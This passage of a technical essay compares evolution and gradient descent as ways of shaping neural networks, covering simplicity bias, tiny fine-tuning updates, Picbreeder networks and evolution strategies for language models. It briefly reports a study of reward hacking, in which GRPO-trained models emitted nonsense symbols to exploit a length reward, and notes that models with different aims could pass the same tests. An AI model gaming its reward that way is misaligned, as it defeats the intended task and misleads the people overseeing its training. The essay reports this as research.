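At least some of the innate fears that look like counterexamples to Turner's argument may not require the genome to encode a concept. According to a commenter on Turner's essay, psychologists used to think that people have a hardwired fear of snakes and spiders, but more recent research suggests that such shapes draw extra visual attention, so people learn to fear them more easily.

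Complex instincts, such as the spider's hunting and the deer mouse's burrowing, are stronger evidence of what genes can do, since they show that a genome can specify more than simple behaviour. They don't refute Turner's narrower claim, because a spider can respond to vibrations in its web without first learning a concept of prey.

Another commenter thinks evolution did solve the problem, through "proxy matching". A newly hatched chick has a crude inborn detector for large things that move nearby. These are nearly always its parents, so the detector directs the chick's learning at them, and the chick soon recognises them in detail and follows only them. If a human or a glider is the first large moving thing around, the chick may follow that instead. The commenter extends the idea to jealousy, suggesting that once we are attracted to a particular person, circuits that respond to smiles, laughter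 and eye contact could help the brain learn to detect that this person is attracted to someone else.

Turner replies that the examples of imprinting all start from things the animal can sense, so those things were never inaccessible. He doubts that any such signal is reliable enough to explain why people care so much about, say, punishing cheats. The account of jealousy is speculative, and nobody in the discussion offers an experiment to test it.

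A later review of the essay raises a better objection. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that regulated hunger, mating and responses to danger through the state of the body. The newer parts of the brain receive signals about that state and learn to predict them. Just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off the bodily fear response, so the learned concept and the old circuit are connected after all. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

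*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics, the study of how far genetic differences explain differences between people, to criticise this line of thought. But heritability alone doesn't refute Turner. If a gene made one person's reward circuits respond more strongly to smiling faces, that person might grow up more sociable even though the gene hadn't located any concept of friendship in their brain.

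The disagreement is partly about what counts as access. Everyone involved agrees that genes can influence learned concepts through signals that usually accompany the right thing, and that the brain may learn something else when those signals are misleading. Gradient descent can find a concept inside a network without such signals, because it traces each error back through the weights that helped produce it. If some of those weights represent trees, gradient descent can adjust them without anyone knowing where they are.

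### Why most settings of the weights do something simple

Some results are much easier to reach than others, even when a search can alter everything. Imagine a genome of 20 bits that a cell reads from left to right until it meets a stop signal. If a body plan needs only the first 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 genomes produce it. Only one genome produces a body plan that needs all 20 bits. Random mutation will therefore find the simpler plan far more often, even before selection acts.

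In 2018, Kamaludin Dingle, Chico Camargo and Ard Louis argued that many maps from inputs to outputs behave like this. If the inputs are random, the probability of an output x satisfies roughly

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) − b)

where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, and a and b depend on the map. If a is 1, an output whose description is 10 bits longer has a ceiling about 1,000 times lower. The formula gives only an upper limit, so a simple output can also be rare. Iain Johnston and colleagues applied the idea to biology in 2022. They found that the shapes of RNA molecules and clusters of proteins are much simpler and more symmetrical than we would expect if every possible shape were equally easy for mutation to produce.

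For neural networks, the weights take the place of the genotype and the function that the network computes takes the place of the phenotype. The smallest possible case shows the effect. Take one artificial neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c > 0

and 0 otherwise. Let w₁, w₂ and c each be −1, 0 or 1, which makes 27 settings. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs.

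| Function | Settings that produce it |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 12 |
| Always 1 | 4 |
| 11 others, such as "x₁ and x₂" | 1 each |
| The remaining 3, such as "exactly one of x₁ and x₂" | 0 |

More than half of the settings give the same output for every input, which matters when more than one function fits the training data. Suppose the training examples show that the output is 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), but do not include (1, 1). Two of the functions fit these examples, "always 0", with 12 settings, and "x₁ and x₂", with one. If we pick a setting at random from those that fit, the chance that it outputs 0 for (1, 1) is 12/13, or about 92%.

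Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported the same tendency in larger networks in 2019. Random weights kept producing a few simple functions, even though there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions of seven inputs that are each 0 or 1. If all of them were equally likely, random weights would practically never produce the same one twice.

Gradient descent doesn't pick weights at random, so the counting argument alone can't show what training will find. In a 2021 study, Chris Mingard and colleagues found that on small tasks, stochastic gradient descent tended to reach the same functions as random sampling from the weights that fit the data. In a 2025 study, they weakened the networks' preference for simplicity by changing the spread of the starting weights, and the networks then did worse on new examples of simple patterns.

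A genome's size is a hard limit, but enough data overrides gradient training's preference for simple solutions. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2016 that ordinary image classifiers can memorise random labels for their training pictures. A language model likewise memorises telephone codes and birthdays that follow no rule. "Simple" here means simple for the network to compute, which may not be what an engineer would call simple.

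### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

Engineers who adapt a trained model often restrict the changes on purpose. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves this table W as it is and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

W′ = W + BA

At LoRA's smallest setting, rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the change to each weight is a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column. Training adjusts only 8,192 numbers, but these alter all 16.8 million weights in the matrix. This encodes the update indirectly, much as wiring rules generate a network from a small genome.

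Thinking Machines compared LoRA with training all the weights. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, rank-1 LoRA did just as well, with about 3 million adjustable numbers for a model of 8 billion weights. When a model instead learned to imitate large collections of written answers, low-rank LoRA fell behind once it ran out of capacity.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further with a method called TinyLoRA, which builds the update from patterns that are already strong in W and from fixed random tables. Training sets only how much of each random table to add, and many parts of the model can share the same settings. With only 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, a Qwen model of 7.6 billion weights scored 91% on a set of school-level word problems.

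The size of that gain is unclear, because Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The average score over six mathematics tests is better evidence. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when they trained 13 numbers, to 53.2% when they trained 196, and to 55.2% when they trained every weight. Training 13 numbers therefore produced about two thirds of the improvement that came from training every weight.

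These 26 bytes don't contain a knowledge of mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training only had to change its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, as this explanation would predict. Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining. All the tests were in mathematics.

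In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) extended the result to programming, general knowledge and database queries, using a model with 4 billion weights. They trained a teacher with ordinary LoRA, then trained a TinyLoRA student to match it. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's performance, and its update was on average 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's.

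A short update also allows a guarantee about new problems. Leaving out some smaller terms, with high probability,

accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √(C ln 2 / 2m)

where C is the length of the update in bits and m the number of training problems. With 450,000 problems, an update of 5,000 bits costs about 6 percentage points. One of 500,000 bits costs 62, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. The reason is that there are few short updates, so one that does well on many problems is unlikely to have done so by luck. The guarantee applies only if the new problems come from the same source as the old ones.

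In both studies, the researchers imposed the limit, so the results show that a tiny change is enough for much of the improvement, but not that ordinary training makes one. Zhu and colleagues found that training the TinyLoRA model directly by reinforcement learning gave rewards about 10% lower than learning from a teacher. Like the g-network experiments, their method searches with a large network first and compresses afterwards.

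### One bit per attempt

Small updates may be enough because the reward contains so little information. If a model writes a solution thousands of tokens long and learns only whether it passed, it receives at most one bit. When the chance of passing is p, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, about 0.08 when p is 0.01, and about 0.01 when p is 0.001. A model that almost always fails therefore learns almost nothing from each attempt. In pretraining, by contrast, every token provides a signal, as Patel points out in *Bits per sample*.

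Thinking Machines add up the bits of information that whole training runs can provide, counting at most one bit per attempt. In one of their experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, for at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason by reinforcement learning, made 5.3 million attempts, for at most 5.3 million bits. That would fill less than a millionth of the weights of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B.

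This looks much more like natural selection than pretraining does. An animal's survival is also a single result at the end of a long series of actions, and it doesn't show which actions mattered. Kimura's limit for selection is similarly low, at one bit per generation.

Even so few bits can change behaviour a great deal. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, attributes this to the reward concerning only success, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict every word, including thousands that have no bearing on whether a solution works. To explain why imitating written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning did for the same performance, Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the model has to learn a solution's incidental wording along with its method.

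The essay adds that reinforcement learning works this well only when the model is already close to the desired behaviour. Reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch, since random text would hardly ever earn a reward. The bit count therefore limits only one stage of training. Pretraining supplies far more information and accounts for most of a finished model's knowledge.

### What the gradient cannot tell apart

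Gradient descent acts directly on the circuits that produce a model's behaviour, while selection has to work through genes, development and a lifetime of learning. Critics of the evolution analogy often stress this difference, and they are right about which parts each process can change. But the ability to change every weight does not make gradient descent favour one inner mechanism over another.

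Suppose a small network has to recognise trees. It receives two signals, a for "tree-shaped" and b for "green", and computes w₁a + w₂b. An output above 0.5 counts as "tree". In the training photographs every tree is green and nothing else is, so a and b are both 1 for trees and both 0 otherwise. The loss for each tree is

½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

and its slope is the same in both weights, w₁ + w₂ − 1. Gradient descent therefore always moves the two weights by equal amounts, and the difference between them never changes. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If they start the other way round, they end at 0.3 and 0.7.

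Both networks have a loss of zero. But on a photograph of a bare tree in winter, where a is 1 and b is 0, the first outputs 0.7 and recognises the tree, while the second outputs 0.3 and does not. Training could adjust both weights directly, but the gradient contained no information about which one should be larger.

The same thing happens in networks of any size, because the gradient is zero in every direction that doesn't affect the training loss. Where the weights end up along those directions depends on other factors, such as their starting values or the preference for simple functions. Engineers sometimes add a penalty on large weights, which here would slowly bring both weights to about 0.5 because that reduces the penalty, not because of anything to do with trees.

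Selection has the same limitation. It can favour a gene only for its effects in conditions that the gene's carriers met, which is why a chick's detector for large moving things could spread even though it sometimes picks out a glider. Engineers have an advantage because they can add photographs of bare trees, and training will then move w₁ towards 1 and w₂ towards 0. But first they have to realise that the network might be using colour. That may be difficult for a large model, particularly if the ambiguity is about the model's aims, since two models with different aims could give the same answers to every question the engineers thought to include.

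## Do evolved and gradient-trained networks differ when they do the same task?

Evolution and gradient descent can produce networks that do a task equally well but work differently inside. In the experiments so far, these differences seem to have depended more on what the search rewarded than on whether it used random mutations or gradients. Networks differed most when selection favoured something other than current performance, such as how well a network could learn or how interesting its output was to people.

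### How learning can guide evolution

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in 1987 how learning can guide evolution towards a solution that blind search would miss, even if offspring inherit nothing their parents learned. In their simulation, a gene could either fix a connection's setting or leave the network to learn it.

Suppose a network has 20 connections, each on or off, and only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations is useful. If genes fix every setting, a population of 1,000 random networks has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing that combination. Selection can't approach it step by step either, because a network with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none.

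If a quarter of the genes are right, a quarter are wrong and half are question marks, about three networks in every 1,000 will have no wrong genes, since (3/4)²⁰ is about 0.003. These networks can find the right combination by guessing. One with 10 question marks needs 1,024 guesses on average, and one with 9 needs 512. If networks that succeed sooner leave more offspring, each additional right gene is an advantage, so selection can improve the networks gradually.

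Offspring inherit the question marks, not the settings their parents guessed. Correct genes spread because their carriers have less to learn, an example of the Baldwin effect. This advantage shrinks as learning gets easier. A network with three question marks needs eight guesses on average, so fixing one more connection saves only four. Selection may therefore leave the last few connections to learning for a long time.

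The example assumes that a network recognises the right combination and keeps it. Otherwise, guessing would bring no lasting benefit for selection to favour.

### Training the same network by both methods

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Vazquez, 2026) compares evolution and gradient descent on two small tasks. The journal eLife published the preprint with two reviews. For evolution, the study used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best networks in a population with random changes.

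In the first task, a network pushed a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Both methods produced networks that kept the pole up for the full 1,000 time steps in all 50 test attempts. Midler and Vazquez then gave the networks 10,000 random combinations of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turning. The two networks agreed on the direction of the push far more often than chance would predict, but the share of pushes below a given force differed between them by up to about 12.5 percentage points.

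This difference may have little to do with balancing. The random angles ranged from −1 to 1 radian, but an attempt ended as soon as the pole leaned more than 0.2 radians. So in about 80% of the test situations, the pole had already fallen too far, and neither method had rewarded or punished anything the networks did in those situations.

The second task was to learn facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for example, the network had to output "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". To follow its progress, the researchers measured how differently its hidden neurons responded to different items. Under both methods, the network first separated plants from animals, then birds from fish, and later one bird from another.

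The order probably comes from the data. Plants and animals differ in many of the listed attributes, so separating them removes much more error than separating two birds. Gradient descent makes the fastest improvements first, and we would expect selection to do the same, given the proof that small random mutations follow the gradient on average.

### Selecting networks for how well they learn

Midler and Vazquez also combined the two methods. In every generation, each network trained briefly by gradient descent, and its score afterward determined its chance of having offspring. Each offspring inherited its parent's weights from before training, with small random changes. This avoids the Lamarckian inheritance in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiments, where the g-network copied learned weights.

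After 2,000 generations of this on the pole task, the networks kept the pole up for 5.3 time steps on average, compared with 6.9 for untrained networks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But they pushed in the same direction as the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

On the plants and animals, the networks' error before training was no lower after 4,000 generations than at the start, and at times it was higher. But when fully trained by gradient descent, the evolved networks reached over 99% accuracy in 148 passes through the data, while a network that had not evolved needed 1,597. The evolved networks also no longer learned broad categories first. The distances between items at every level of the hierarchy were already large before training, and they stayed mixed together throughout it.

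Evolving networks that learn faster took about 40 million training passes (4,000 generations of 100 networks, with 100 passes each) and saved a single network about 1,450. An engineer with only one task would do better to train an ordinary network. Evolving faster learning makes more sense for animals, because each new individual has to learn again and benefits from the selection of its ancestors.

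### How much of the benefit comes from selection?

One reviewer asked how much of the effect was due to selection. The paper has no null model, a comparison that leaves out the supposed cause to see whether the effect appears anyway. The reviewer suggested one in which a network is repeatedly trained briefly and given random noise in its weights, without any selection.

The weights began between −0.1 and 0.1, and each generation added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 4,000 generations without selection, the noise would add up to a typical size of 0.01 × √4,000, or about 0.63, which is six times the largest starting weight. Larger starting weights can by themselves change how fast a network learns and in what order. Random drift is therefore a serious concern and might explain part of both results. Choosing parents at random, with everything else unchanged, would show how much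 it explains.

The other reviewer offered an explanation that fits this possibility. Evolution may have pushed apart the network's internal responses to all the items. Gradient descent would then only need to attach the right attributes to each item, without first discovering the categories. On this account, the network inherited well-separated responses that are easy to label, but no knowledge of plants and animals.

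Both reviewers also questioned the setup. Offspring inherited every weight at some precision, which the first reviewer thought was an implausible mechanism for evolution. A genome could not store a mammal's synapses that way. Evolution also prepares animals for many tasks, whereas these networks evolved and learned on the same one. Each new generation came from only three parents, and the networks were scored for selection after 100 passes, although even the fastest learners needed 148 to reach the required accuracy. Different settings might give quite different results.

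The method is not new either. Hinton and Nowlan had already let evolution shape what a network starts with and left the rest to learning. In 2017 Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced MAML, which uses gradient descent to find starting weights from which a few steps of training give good results. A 2018 paper by Fernando and colleagues has the Baldwin effect in its title. ES-MAML, from 2020, finds the starting weights with an evolutionary method instead of gradient descent, which is very close to what Midler and Vazquez did.

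These predecessors weaken the paper's claim to novelty, but they support its broader point that an outer search can improve learning without passing on learned weights. They also show that the outer search needn't be evolutionary, since MAML also optimizes performance after learning and uses gradients throughout.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

A striking contrast between evolved and trained networks involves pictures from Picbreeder, a website launched in 2008 where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it.

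Each picture came from its own CPPN, the kind of small pattern-generating network that HyperNEAT uses to produce weights. Here the network computed each pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. Lineages started from very small networks, and mutations added neurons and connections over the generations.

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined the network behind a well-known Picbreeder image of a skull. They then trained a second network by gradient descent to draw the same skull, using the same arrangement of layers but random starting weights. The two pictures look identical.

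The only inputs are pixel positions, so one can also draw each neuron's response across the image as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and mostly stay that way. Some neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, the pictures show irregular patches with a lot of fine detail, and the left and right sides match only in the final output, after 12 layers.

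Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, such changes smeared or broke up the picture without producing anything like a new expression. The researchers tried to pick printed examples that showed both networks at their best, but they also published the full set.

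They call the trained network's organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity, such as the skull's symmetry, in several separate pieces, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another. The opposite is a "unified factored" representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart.

A much smaller example shows how two networks can agree everywhere and still differ in this way. Let x be a pixel's horizontal position, with zero in the middle. One network computes the brightness as

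w × |x|

and another computes it as

a × max(x, 0) + b × max(−x, 0)

If w, a and b are all 0.5, the two networks give the same output for every x. Raising w to 0.6 brightens both sides equally, but raising a to 0.6 brightens only the right side. If new examples show a brighter right side and include nothing from the left, gradient descent will therefore brighten both sides in the first network and only the right side in the second. Brightening both sides is an advantage only if the new picture is symmetrical too.

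Kumar and colleagues considered whether the trained network might look orderly if they combined its neurons differently. The contrast with the evolved network remained when they tried one standard way of combining them, and when they moved all the weights together in random directions. It also appeared in two other Picbreeder images and in networks with a more standard type of neuron.

However, the two skull networks differed in more than how they got their weights. The bred network originally had 57 connections. Gradient descent could not reproduce the skull with that sparse wiring, so the researchers converted the bred network into full layers, in which every neuron can connect to every neuron in the next layer. Most of the extra connections do nothing in the converted copy. Gradient descent could use them all, and nothing in its objective discouraged it from drawing the left and right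 sides separately.

### Evolving towards a fixed picture

The bred network's order could have several causes. Visitors to Picbreeder had no fixed target and chose images by human taste, and their networks started simple and grew gradually. Kumar and colleagues expect that evolution towards a single fixed objective would often produce fractured networks too, and they do not claim that gradient descent always does.

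Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, had already tested the effect of a fixed target. They tried to evolve each of six Picbreeder images again, using the site's own algorithm and type of network. A program replaced the human visitors and favoured the pictures that most resembled the target. Each run had a population of 150 and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

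| Picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections on Picbreeder | Average connections when re-evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | none succeeded |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | none succeeded |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | none succeeded |

On Picbreeder, the skull's lineage passed through pictures that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors kept these because they liked them, whereas a program looking for a skull would have discarded them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a search that rewards resemblance patches one part of the picture after another, adding a little structure to the network each time. They think this explains both the failures and the larger networks.

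The failures are less surprising given that the skull became a target only after a visitor to Picbreeder had found it. Visitors found thousands of interesting pictures, but they were free to find any of them, which is much easier than reproducing a specific one. Woolley and Stanley concede that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch.

The comparison of sizes has a similar problem, because the extra connections could come partly from a longer search. The algorithm adds neurons and connections over time, and successful runs for the crescent took 3,500 generations on average instead of 12. Penalizing size, or comparing networks after equal numbers of generations, would help separate the effect of the longer search from the effect of having a target. Woolley and Stanley also compared only the size of the networks, not whether a single weight controlled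 something like the mouth.

Even so, the experiment shows that evolution by itself doesn't guarantee the compact networks found on Picbreeder. The algorithm and the type of network were the same, but the results changed when the researchers changed what the algorithm selected for.

### Letting AI models choose the pictures

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of Picbreeder that replaced people with AI models able to take in both pictures and text. In each session, a model chose parents for 20 generations and then published one picture. Each full run produced 2,000 published pictures.

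The models tended to return to the same few ideas. To measure variety, the researchers had a model write captions for the pictures and calculated how widely the captions' meanings were spread. The standard setup scored 0.696, hardly more than random choice at 0.692, while the human collection scored 0.730. Giving the models 1,000 different personalities, such as a bored teenager's, raised the score to 0.734. But 10–20% of the resulting pictures were noisy patterns that resembled nothing in particular, so the higher score doesn't mean the pictures were as good as the human ones.

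In one run, the models bred a rough skull, which could be compared with the two earlier skulls. Earle and colleagues changed each weight by up to 1 in either direction and looked at the weights that altered the picture most. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still resembled a skull, but no single weight clearly opened the mouth or closed an eye.

This suggests that a network can become fairly orderly without human choices, though the only example is one picture of a skull. The researchers point out that gradient descent had to draw a different picture, and that the skull's network grew gradually while the trained network had a fixed arrangement of layers.

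The models also had a goal, since the prompt told them to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary from Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, stresses that there was no target image and no explicit definition of progress. The goal was much looser than matching one particular skull, but it still ruled out many images that a curious visitor might have kept.

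A useful next comparison would be with networks that grew for equally long but were selected at random. They might also respond smoothly to small changes, because their neurons compute simple functions such as waves and bell curves, and new neurons build on existing patterns. If they do, most of the order would come from how the networks grow and little from who chooses them.

Selection could also contribute through something like the Baldwin effect. Visitors have more reason to continue from a picture whose mutations produce new faces and expressions than from one whose 15 offspring are nearly all ruined. Lineages that vary in useful ways would then last longer, even though nobody looks at their wiring. Gradient descent on a fixed picture has no such effect, because the loss depends only on the current network's output and not on what nearby networks would produce.

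### Adding a penalty for disorder

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) found in *Are UFOs Real?* that changing the loss can reduce disorder, so a fixed target and gradient descent do not make it unavoidable. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the skull comparison. A UFO, or "unified factored organizer", is a second network that trains alongside the main one.

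The second network is an autoencoder. In one version, it reduces each neuron's pattern across the whole image to two numbers and then tries to reconstruct the pattern. The main network's loss becomes

loss = error on the picture + λ × reconstruction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A symmetrical pattern is easier to reconstruct from two numbers than an irregular one, so gradient descent now has a reason to prefer it. The autoencoder trains only on the parts of each pattern that it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it might adapt to the irregular parts, and the pressure to remove them would weaken.

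Sheppard and colleagues used this to train networks to draw a Picbreeder butterfly. In the successful runs, more neurons had symmetrical patterns than in ordinary training. The results varied with the random starting weights, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. The method resembles compression through a g-network, but it penalises irregular activity without changing the number of adjustable weights.

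| Network | Did it grow gradually? | What guided the search | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Picbreeder skull | Yes | Human interest | Symmetrical parts, some under the control of single weights |
| Skull from Earle and colleagues | Yes | AI models looking for familiar objects | Fairly smooth changes, but no weight with a clear meaning |
| Re-evolved images of Woolley and Stanley | Yes | Resemblance to a fixed picture | Larger networks where the search succeeded |
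| Trained skull of Kumar and colleagues | No | Gradient descent towards a fixed picture | Irregular and asymmetrical parts |
| Trained butterfly of Sheppard and colleagues | No | The same, with a penalty for disorder | More symmetrical parts in some runs |

None of these experiments changes the search method while keeping the target, the network's growth and the starting point the same. Comparing the two skulls therefore can't show that mutation and selection produce better-organised networks than gradients do. One missing experiment is to use gradient descent to train a gradually growing network on each of the skull's ancestors in turn, from the crescent to the doughnut to the dish.

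Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether their penalty helps a network generalise. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to divide whole numbers modulo 97, where counting starts again from zero after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. There are 9,312 of these problems, and the network trained on half of them.

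Networks on this task often solve all the training problems long before they can solve unseen ones, a delayed improvement called grokking. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, a network typically needed 98,000 training steps to solve at least 99% of the unseen problems. Adding the most effective version of the new penalty reduced this to 8,000. Without the ordinary penalty, networks typically needed about 1.26 million steps, or 11,000 with the new penalty, but two of the eight networks with only the new penalty had still not reached 99% after 4 million steps.

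Part of the benefit may come from requiring the network's activity to fit through a narrow channel. In one version, an autoencoder with fixed random weights cut the typical time from 98,000 steps to 33,000, while one that learned cut it to 13,000. But in another version, the fixed autoencoder prevented seven of eight networks from succeeding within 150,000 steps.

The transformers trained without the new penalty also had regular internal patterns by the time they finally solved the new problems. These patterns had formed gradually during training. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore find an orderly solution to a fixed task, at least when the task has a compact rule and training continues long enough.

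### Looking for fractures in large models

The evidence for fractured representations in language models is much less direct, because no one can draw everything a language model would answer as a single picture. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly counted 9 things in all three trials when told that someone had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but gave a wrong total all three times when the objects were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They suggest that the model had not learned a single way of counting that works for any kind of object.

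Six trials on a model from 2020 can't establish this. The training text may also contain more sums about pencils and pens than about ducks and geese. A model could have one mechanism for adding and still fail to pass it the right numbers when the question is about geese.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that such errors become rarer in larger models, but argue that the fractures may remain inside, as they do in the trained skull network, whose output also looks perfect. This is possible, but it means they treat wrong answers as evidence for their hypothesis without treating correct answers as evidence against it. Only evidence about a model's internal workings could show whether the fractures remain.

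Researchers could get that evidence by finding and disabling the parts of a model that add up pencils. If the model then couldn't add up geese either, it would be using at least some of the same parts for both. If it still added up geese correctly, that would suggest it uses separate parts, provided no backup mechanism had taken over. Repeating the test in models of different sizes would show whether larger models use more of the same parts for both tasks or just make fewer visible mistakes.

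## What changes when a language model is fine-tuned by evolution instead of reinforcement learning?

Researchers can compare the two training methods by fine-tuning copies of the same pretrained large language model, one with reinforcement learning and the other with evolution strategies (ES), which tries random changes to the weights. The two copies often score about equally on the task they were trained for, but their weights end up far apart, and they can differ in which other abilities they keep.

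### Varying the weights or varying the answers

Each round of ES starts with a single model, the parent. A program makes N copies, called offspring, and adds different small random numbers to the weights of each. All the offspring attempt the same problems and get a score. The program then discards them and moves the parent:

new weights = old weights + (α/N)(Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N)

Here α sets the step size, and εᵢ is the list of random numbers that the program multiplies by the mutation size σ and adds to the parent's weights to make offspring i. Zᵢ is the offspring's score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If three offspring solve 50%, 40% and 30% of the problems, their Z values are about 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update then moves the parent's weights in the direction of the first offspring's change and in the opposite direction to the third's,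 while the second's has no effect.

In most of these comparisons, the reinforcement learning method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It keeps the weights fixed while the model writes several answers to the same question. The answers differ because the program picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities. GRPO standardises the rewards much as ES does, then calculates how each weight affected the probability of each token and adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely. Every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, whether or not it helped.

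Evolution strategies (ES) use less memory because they don't need backpropagation. They can also score several outputs together. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES to reward the relationship between a model's answer to a question and a second answer about its own knowledge. The paper compares this to evolution, which selects whole "patterns of life" instead of single actions. Reinforcement learning could also reward the two answers together by treating them as one episode with a single reward.

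### Arithmetic puzzles and very short answers

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to all the weights of seven Qwen and Llama models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion each. Most of the team works at Cognizant AI Lab, which develops the method. The models learned Countdown, a puzzle in which a few given numbers must be combined to reach a target, as in 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950. Each round used only 30 offspring, while earlier work on much smaller networks had used 10,000 or more.

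ES raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points on average, compared with about 21 for GRPO and 18 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. All three evaluated the same number of training problems. But Abdi, Gupta and colleagues at Berkeley got very different results for GRPO when they repeated the comparison on two small models. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), they found GRPO ahead on both.

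| Model | Who trained it | Countdown accuracy with ES | Best accuracy with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

For the Llama model, the two groups report similar results for ES but different results for GRPO, so much of ES's apparent advantage may come from a weak GRPO baseline. Abdi and colleagues also tested both methods on three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO was ahead in five of the six comparisons, by at most about 4 points.

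Qiu and colleagues also tested for reward hacking by training a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. For "Name one primary color", that answer was "Red", so any three characters would earn the full reward. Models trained with GRPO sometimes learned to produce nonsense symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. A stronger penalty prevented this. Models trained with ES had no such penalty and never produced nonsense in the four runs at each setting.

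The researchers also measured KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. At its best setting, ES earned an average reward of 0.919 with a divergence of 0.81. The best GRPO setting earned 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that GRPO sometimes produces a hack because it picks tokens at random, and then reinforces it. The offspring models in ES always used the most probable token, so a rare nonsense answer had little chance to earn a reward. This difference in how the models generated answers has little to do with evolution. Qiu and colleagues also argue that ES favours weights whose neighbours score well too, while a hack may work only at one precise setting. But some hacks may survive small changes to the weights, and ES would not select against those. As with the cheetah that ran instead of tumbling,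 the evidence comes from one task, and the paper doesn't report how many runs were hacked.

### How far the weights move

Networks often lose old abilities as they learn new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. To test for it, Abdi and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations for short descriptions. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 rounds, but the HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO.

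After 500 rounds, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as GRPO had. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while ES changed far more of them. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to these large, widespread changes, although they tested only one old ability in one model.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, explain why ES moves so far. Like blind mutation, ES keeps moving the weights at random in directions that don't affect the score, and in a large model nearly all directions are like this. After T rounds on a model with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is about

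α²Td/N

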